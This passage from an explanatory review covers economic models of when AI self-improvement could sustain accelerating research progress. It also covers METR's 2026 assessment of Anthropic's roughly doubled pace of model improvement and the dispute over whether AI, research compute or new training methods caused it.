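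A small experiment could miss programme A's dependence. With 200 designs in each group, the standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so A's three-point gap could easily be chance, though B's 13-point gap is unlikely to be. Programme A would need roughly 1,600 designs per group for its gap to be twice the standard error, and more if hits cluster on a few easy targets.

A single round may also not show the full effect. If programme A's two groups reached 35% and 23% in round three, the share of the improvement since round one that is lost would rise from 20% to 48%.

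## Economic models of when AI research sustains its own acceleration

Economists treat research as production, with people and equipment as inputs and better technology as the output. Several recent papers use this approach to work out when AI self-improvement would keep speeding up with a fixed staff and a fixed supply of chips. Their answers differ, partly because nobody has measured some of the most important quantities.

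### How research produces progress

Most of these papers build on a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, known as a research production function. If A is the level of AI technology and R is the amount of research, A grows at the rate

δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β).

The constant δ sets the overall pace. λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as much research to double its rate of progress. β measures how much harder each advance makes the next. When β is positive, a fixed amount of research produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that researchers have already made.

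In a self-improvement loop, better AI also adds to R, so the outcome depends on whether research grows faster than its difficulty. Forethought illustrates this with a fixed set of chips that runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress accelerates, even though ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress would stay at a constant pace if each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last.

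Forethought expresses this as a single number, the returns to software research (r), which is how many times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress on fixed hardware speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, though software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before.

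The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which usually means the number of researchers. Forethought and Tadepalli have collected estimates from several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 to 1.4, in three analyses |
| Training data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
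| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

The ranges around these numbers are wide, at 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and 0.4 to 3.6 for one of the computer vision estimates. Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is 1 to 4, because most estimates leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run.

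All these estimates come from periods when computing power was also growing, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with fixed hardware. The reduction is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the dividing line falls in the middle of the resulting range.

### Whether labour can replace compute

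How much a fixed supply of chips matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of research compute and one unit of cognitive labour, meaning thinking done by people or AI, and gives both the same weight. AI then multiplies the labour while the compute stays the same. Total research effort grows by the following factors:

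| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Extra labour can raise research effort without limit if the elasticity of substitution is one or more, but can at most double it if the elasticity is 0.5. At zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

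Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor in the research production function. They consider a case where AI can fully replace human researchers and the supply of chips is fixed. If the elasticity is above one, progress explodes when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above one. If the elasticity is below one, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant human staff could then produce an explosion without AI.

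They estimate the elasticity from the way four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will increase its compute per worker by a percentage equal to the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu have just 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, and they get opposite answers depending on how they define the compute input:

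| Compute input | Estimated elasticity | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute |
| Number of experiments as large as the biggest training runs | −0.10 | Compute is a bottleneck |

(An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

The answers conflict because training runs grew much faster than computing got cheaper. Over several years at a hypothetical laboratory, wages double, the price of computing falls by 90%, and the staff grows tenfold. Research compute and the largest training run both grow a thousandfold.

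| | Total research compute | Full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of labour relative to this input | Rises 20-fold | Falls 50-fold |
| Amount of this input per worker | Rises 100-fold | Falls 10-fold |
| Implied elasticity | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Measured in total compute, the laboratory has moved strongly towards the input that got cheaper. But a full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much, and the laboratory can afford no more of them than it could at the start. The number of experiments per worker has fallen much less than their relative price has risen, which suggests that labour is a poor substitute for experiments.

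The data on research compute are weak. Whitfill and Wu lacked direct figures, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. The two sources may define research differently, and a wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, because the calculation relies on changes over time. But assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of full-size experiments, so the data can't show a laboratory choosing to run more or fewer.

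Whitfill and Wu report that their results stay similar under various checks. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. However, another way of calculating the price of compute lowers the first estimate to 0.89, below the dividing line. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if total compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs should barely have changed the result. It changed the result completely, which seems to me the best reason to take the bottleneck seriously.

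The central disagreement is over how well small experiments predict large ones. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest model, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A fixed advantage like this raises the limit on research effort but doesn't remove it. For the limit to keep rising, AI would have to learn what it needs from ever smaller experiments.

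Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They would like laboratories to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to be informative. In the example above, twice the labour raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the labour multiplies effort by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively. Those results are easier to distinguish, but a tenfold increase is further from anything a manager has experienced.

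### Capability and efficiency

Whitfill and Wu model an AI that can do everything a researcher does, while Tadepalli models the period when AI can do only part of the work. Older models treat the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading expert. Tadepalli avoids this implication by dividing research into many tasks, each of which a person or an AI has to do.

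In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. It rises when AI starts to do a task that only people could do before. Efficiency is how much output AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. It rises when, for example, AI starts to write better code with the same amount of compute.

Total research effort can't exceed either of these limits:

L + X and L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

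L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour measured in human researchers, α is capability, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. For a laboratory with 100 researchers, this means:

- If AI can do half the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research effort equals that of about 590 people at most, because people still have to do the other half.
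- If AI can do 99% of the tasks but the chips supply only as much AI labour as 100 people, research effort equals that of 200 people at most.

Capability and efficiency therefore can't make up for each other. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit research, and if only capability improves, a laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks. The acceleration can sustain itself only if AI labour and the second limit both more than double each time total research to date doubles.

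Tadepalli checks each condition by dividing a rate of progress by the growth rate of research staff. The rates are logarithmic, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year. For efficiency, the ratio is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The 0.86 means that research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. The 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, is a weighted average of four estimates. The estimate with half the weight, 1.17 a year, is how fast the compute needed to run a model falls for a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other three, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, come from training.

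Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it on software and research tasks. The capability ratio is

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45.

(The rounded numbers shown here give 3.47.)

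| Number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.93 | Yearly growth of the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023 |
| 0.46 | Share of that growth due to better software, not more training compute |
| 1.31 | How quickly a longer time horizon reduces the work that only people can do |
| 0.39 | One minus the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61 |
| 0.86 | Yearly growth of research staff |

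A value of 1.31 means that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli estimates this value from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks that took more than one hour lowers the estimate to 0.52 and the capability ratio to about 1.4. Keeping 1.31 but setting the elasticity between tasks to zero has almost the same effect on the ratio. Making both changes lowers the ratio to about 0.5, so the capability condition holds under either pessimistic assumption alone but not under both.

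To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that meet both conditions when the inputs vary over ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. It is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and different ranges would give a different share. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

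### Growing compute behind the efficiency figures

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments and for training new models, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop the acceleration. Tadepalli mentions an alternative measure of research input that includes experimental compute and grows by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. Using it would lower the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.80, which fails the condition.

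The lowest of the four efficiency estimates comes from a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language models with and without later improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and only the remaining factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If only the scale-independent gains remained once compute stopped growing, the efficiency ratio would be about 0.1.

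That is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If compute were fixed, they might look for methods that work better at the scale they have. Historical data can't separate these explanations, because compute grew throughout the period.

### A reproduction number for AI improvements

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

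(recursive gain × operational closure) / frontier hardening.

Recursive gain is how much a small increase in capability could raise research productivity. Operational closure is the fraction of that potential gain that reaches the successor. Frontier hardening is how much the same increase in capability reduces the productivity of further research. The reproduction number is recursive gain times operational closure, divided by frontier hardening. Suppose an improvement could make research 6% more productive, half of that gain reaches the successor, and further progress becomes 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 3% divided by 2%, or 1.5. If further progress becomes 4% harder instead, it is 0.75.

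The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above one, and fades if it is below one. This explains Burtsev's two warnings against judging a loop by how fast its capabilities rise.

A loop can start to amplify itself long before anyone notices an acceleration. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.1, improvements take six months to feed back into research, and progress is getting harder so quickly that, without feedback, a small lead in capability would shrink by 63% a year. In Burtsev's equations, the lead instead grows by about 7% a year and takes more than ten years to double, which is too slow to distinguish from the ordinary variation in AI progress.

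Progress can also be fast without self-amplification. More chips and more researchers speed up the whole process, including the rate at which ideas run out, so in the basic model they leave the reproduction number unchanged. Feedback can still save a lot of time even if the reproduction number never reaches one. In one such scenario of Burtsev's, it cuts the time to reach a high level of capability from 96 years to 74. These scenarios illustrate the equations and are not forecasts, because nobody has directly measured recursive gain, operational closure or frontier hardening.

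Measurements at one company might not be enough, since laboratories learn from each other. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so together they amplify improvements that would fade in either one alone. A rival's ideas are an outside input to a single laboratory, but they are part of the industry's feedback loop.

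### What laboratories would have to measure

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to testing such a condition with real data. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of these three numbers is greater than one:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in AI capability;
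- the percentage increase in capability from a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency.

They base their measure of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Each extra ECI point multiplies that measure by about 2.7. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to triple each year. They set the third number at 6.5. With these values, the condition holds if one extra ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

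They estimate that the actual increase is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. This is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and their labour is only part of research effort. But an average since early 2025 could hide a larger effect from the latest models.

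The conclusion also depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. In a short note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

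Laboratories could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how much of their technical progress comes from AI, and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI. The spending figures are useful because, for a company that minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. The figures would need frequent updates. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

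Even an accurate measurement would apply only to the present. If a piece of code already runs at half its chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed, however quickly it does so. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows as the easy improvements run out.

### Cycle time

In Tadepalli's equations, improvement is continuous, and the level of technology becomes infinite within a finite time when both conditions hold. Ord points out that a real loop moves in steps, each lasting one generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, the loop can complete only a limited number of steps by any given date, so the level of technology can't become infinite however large the steps are.

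Suppose each generation doubles capability. If generations take 24 months, then 12, then 6, and continue to halve, infinitely many fit within 48 months. If they can't get shorter than three months, they reach that minimum in the fourth generation. From then on, capability doubles every three months, so it grows 16-fold a year, but the growth rate stops rising.

Forethought is more hopeful about shortening the cycle. A laboratory that makes training 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a better model. Forethought therefore thinks long training runs are more likely to delay a software-driven explosion than to prevent one. Ord doubts that the generation time can get close to zero. Some cycles are very short, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, but they improve only a small part of the system and probably soon stop producing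 gains. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research a laboratory does.

Ord argues that whether growth heads towards infinity depends on the whole future course of the process, so data from a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude it without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. A measured response above one is still limited evidence of an explosion. Knowing how fast the generation time is falling, and how much further it could fall, would add to that evidence. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

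Ord also warns against relying on time horizons, which Tadepalli uses to estimate capability. A model's time horizon could become infinite because it stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task tested, but the model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

### Inputs the models hold fixed or leave out

| Model | Human labour | Compute | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
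| Forethought | AI has replaced it | Fixed | Counts better data as better software |
| Whitfill and Wu | Fixed | Fixed | Left out |
| Tadepalli | Fixed | Fixed for running AI; left out for experiments and training | Left out |
| Burtsev | Part of general research productivity | Part of general research productivity, with a separate limit in one version | Left out |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed in the basic model; grows with economic output in a richer one | In the richer models but not in the calculation |

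Holding an input fixed is different from removing it. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, and the second limit on research effort is proportional to the number of people. With no people, that limit is zero and progress stops, even if both conditions for an explosion held before the people were removed.

None of the models treats physical experiments as a separate input. This is reasonable for research on AI software, where tests run on computers, but it limits what an acceleration in that research would imply for other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while a lack of data held back broad ones.

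Fresh data may be the most serious omission, because it could have produced some of the measured efficiency gains. Laboratories kept buying and collecting data throughout the years measured. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering and better training tasks. They also cite the opposite view, that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If half of Tadepalli's 0.92 depended on a continuing supply of new data, losing that supply would lower the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to about 0.53. Nobody yet knows the real proportion, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any public estimates even of how much laboratories spend on data.

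## Anthropic's faster benchmark gains in 2026 and the dispute over their cause

The economic models depend on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, and outsiders rarely see the records that could show it. In November 2026, after studying such records at Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Most of the argument since then has been about the cause. Anthropic was also buying chips, hiring researchers and changing its training methods, any of which could have made its models' scores rise faster.

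### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) between 12 August and 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

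The records included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. These scores matter because a model can help build its successor before the public knows the model exists. But METR had to rely on records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

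Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published assessment, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists information about compute and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. An outsider would need both, among other things, to work out the cause of an acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

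### What the 1.9-fold figure measures

The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how difficulty is distributed across benchmark tasks, give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

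When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing it with them would understate its progress.

A faster pace is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. If a company's models normally gain 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 15, the models gain 30 points that year but only 15 the next.

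The obvious candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic announced in early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump followed by the old pace. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the gains could still reflect both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview plus a smaller change of pace also matched the data well.

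| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's jump plus a change of pace | 1.63 to 1.69 |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence as well | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Most but not all of the METR team agreed with this judgement.

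### Why benchmark progress is getting harder to measure

A capabilities index has to estimate a model's ability from the questions it gets right. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, the research group Epoch AI built such an index for mathematics. It assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The model has a 50% chance when its ability equals the question's difficulty.

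This formula shows why a test becomes less useful when models get nearly everything right, a problem known as saturation. On a test of 100 equally difficult questions, going from 50 correct answers to 67 implies the same increase in ability as going from 98 to 99. The second improvement depends on a single question, so a lucky guess or a mistake in the answer key could produce it.

METR's time horizons have the same problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) described an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models had solved most of the available tasks, few long tasks remained, and METR had often guessed how long a person would need for the longest ones.

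Trends in time horizons are more reliable than individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check for one bias that might also affect the trend. If the most skilled testers attempted the hardest tasks, their fast times would make those tasks seem easier than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

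Adding harder tasks helps with saturation, but a benchmark also needs the right kinds of task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models still do worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

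An index made mostly of checkable tasks could start rising twice as fast while models barely improved at choices nobody can grade quickly, such as which research direction to pursue. This seriously limits its use for studying a self-improvement loop, because AI research includes many such choices. Laboratories also concentrate on tasks with automatic checkers because models can practise on them, so the index favours the skills laboratories work hardest to improve.

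Selection can distort a trend in other ways. A chart of record scores leaves out models that didn't set a record, and more frequent releases can make progress look faster even if the models improve at the same pace. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to guard against this. dprkay raises the opposite concern, that an index may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

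### The earlier acceleration and reasoning models

AI progress had already sped up once before coding agents were good enough to explain it. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, fitting each curve to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. Three of the measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, showed clear acceleration. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

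The cause isn't clear. Within a few months, laboratories began to use more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power to answer each question and trained them to write out their reasoning, and Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes. The growth rate is also uncertain, because several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures well.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that laboratories have concentrated on in training. Epoch AI suggests that this difference may explain the lack of acceleration. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

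The same development may explain Anthropic's faster gains. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments begun that year, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by looking at each laboratory separately. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. If reasoning models caused the first change and AI coding help caused the second, OpenAI might have been expected to speed up again, but each laboratory seems to have sped up only once. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reasoning training later.

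A new training method would fit the timing, even if AI contributed nothing to the research. But METR saw evidence that outsiders can't see, and it concluded that the causes had changed during the year. A new training method should produce one lasting increase in the pace of benchmark gains, whereas a self-improvement loop might keep increasing it. A steady pace wouldn't rule out the loop, however, because research might be getting harder as fast as AI is getting better at it.

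### Who or what deserves the credit

METR estimates that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. The estimate is subjective, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR thinks other factors probably had a large influence when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic, too, attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. It said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly, and it kept the details private. The large jump in early 2026 may therefore have depended on human research, an outside input that a self-improvement loop would have to do without.

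The staff METR interviewed did not agree on how much AI had contributed. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment cited hiring, and that one of them ranked it above every other cause. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Outsiders can't check how METR weighed these views, because Anthropic also redacted the reasons for the 80% figure.

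### From doubled progress to tenfold labour uplift

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this multiplier, the labour uplift, in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. **From capabilities to algorithms.** A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and on how well its algorithms use that compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all the extra progress. If each used to contribute half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of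 the acceleration and AI's share of it.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √labour × √compute. If AI raises only the labour, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. **From a brief speed-up to a lasting one.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. AI therefore has to provide more and more uplift just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift has reached about ten.

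The result is close to the average of 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls about their own work, though METR treats those polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's method also agrees with an earlier estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, which puts the speed-up at 1.6 for engineering and about 1.15 for overall progress. Reversing Cotra's first two steps turns an uplift of 1.6 into an acceleration of 1.13 to 1.18. This agreement shows only that the two estimates account for bottlenecks similarly, since neither is based on a direct measurement of the overall effect.

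The squaring in the second step also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The following figures assume that training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and that AI caused the whole acceleration:

| Acceleration in overall progress | Acceleration in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

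Different ways of analysing AECI imply productivity gains ranging from modest to enormous, even though they all use much the same scores.

The assumption about experiments matters just as much. The square roots correspond to an elasticity of substitution of one. If it were 2, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take only about six times as much labour. If it were 0.5, no amount of extra labour, including AI labour, could more than double the pace without more research compute. A real doubling of overall progress would be evidence that research compute is not such a severe bottleneck, unless research compute also grew faster than before.

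METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures labour uplift more directly. In its pilot study, participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR assigned the models at random, so more skilled people could not choose the better one, which makes the study much stronger evidence of cause than a rising benchmark score. But the study covers only one easily graded task, and it compares two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show the uplift over working without AI.

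### The compute behind the extra experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. The interviews fit this argument, since extra experiments need chips to run on. Brinsa quotes a researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

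Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies labour by K and the laboratory multiplies its research compute by K, progress speeds up by a factor of K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this increase and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

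How far AI's share falls depends on how much extra compute the researchers received. Suppose AI multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers by ten:

| Research compute relative to its earlier trend | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% |
| 3.2 times as much | 57% |
| 5.4 times as much | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 44% |

AI's share would drop below half only if research compute rose to more than about 5.4 times its earlier trend. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But the trend already includes steady fourfold growth, and the total doesn't show how much went to research. If research previously used a fifth of the company's compute, shifting all the rest to research would multiply research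 compute by only five.

However, if Anthropic increased research compute in step with labour, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress in Tadepalli's model would take only three times as much of each, rather than a tenfold uplift. A threefold increase above trend is much easier to believe. Cotra's tenfold uplift and Tadepalli's 44% therefore don't fit together well, because Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute did not speed up.

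Tadepalli's calculation also assumes that extra compute costs no more than the compute a laboratory already has. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that Tadepalli concedes this is probably false. A laboratory has to buy extra chips or take them away from training and customers. If chips become more expensive as the laboratory uses more of them, it will buy fewer, and AI's share will be larger.

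The dispute is partly about what it means for AI to cause an acceleration. If Anthropic increased research compute because AI had given researchers more ideas to test, both compute and ideas would have grown more slowly without AI, and it would be reasonable to credit AI with the full 80%. But Tadepalli's smaller share is closer to how much of the acceleration would have happened if research compute had stayed on its old trend. A self-improvement loop with a fixed supply of chips would have only that smaller share.

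Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much compute its researchers used each month. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company proposes to report. The figures would need to start before October 2025 to show whether research compute began growing faster when the scores did.

### Naam's doubts about a self-sustaining loop

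Cotra warns that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Six weeks before METR's assessment, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that this is unlikely. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

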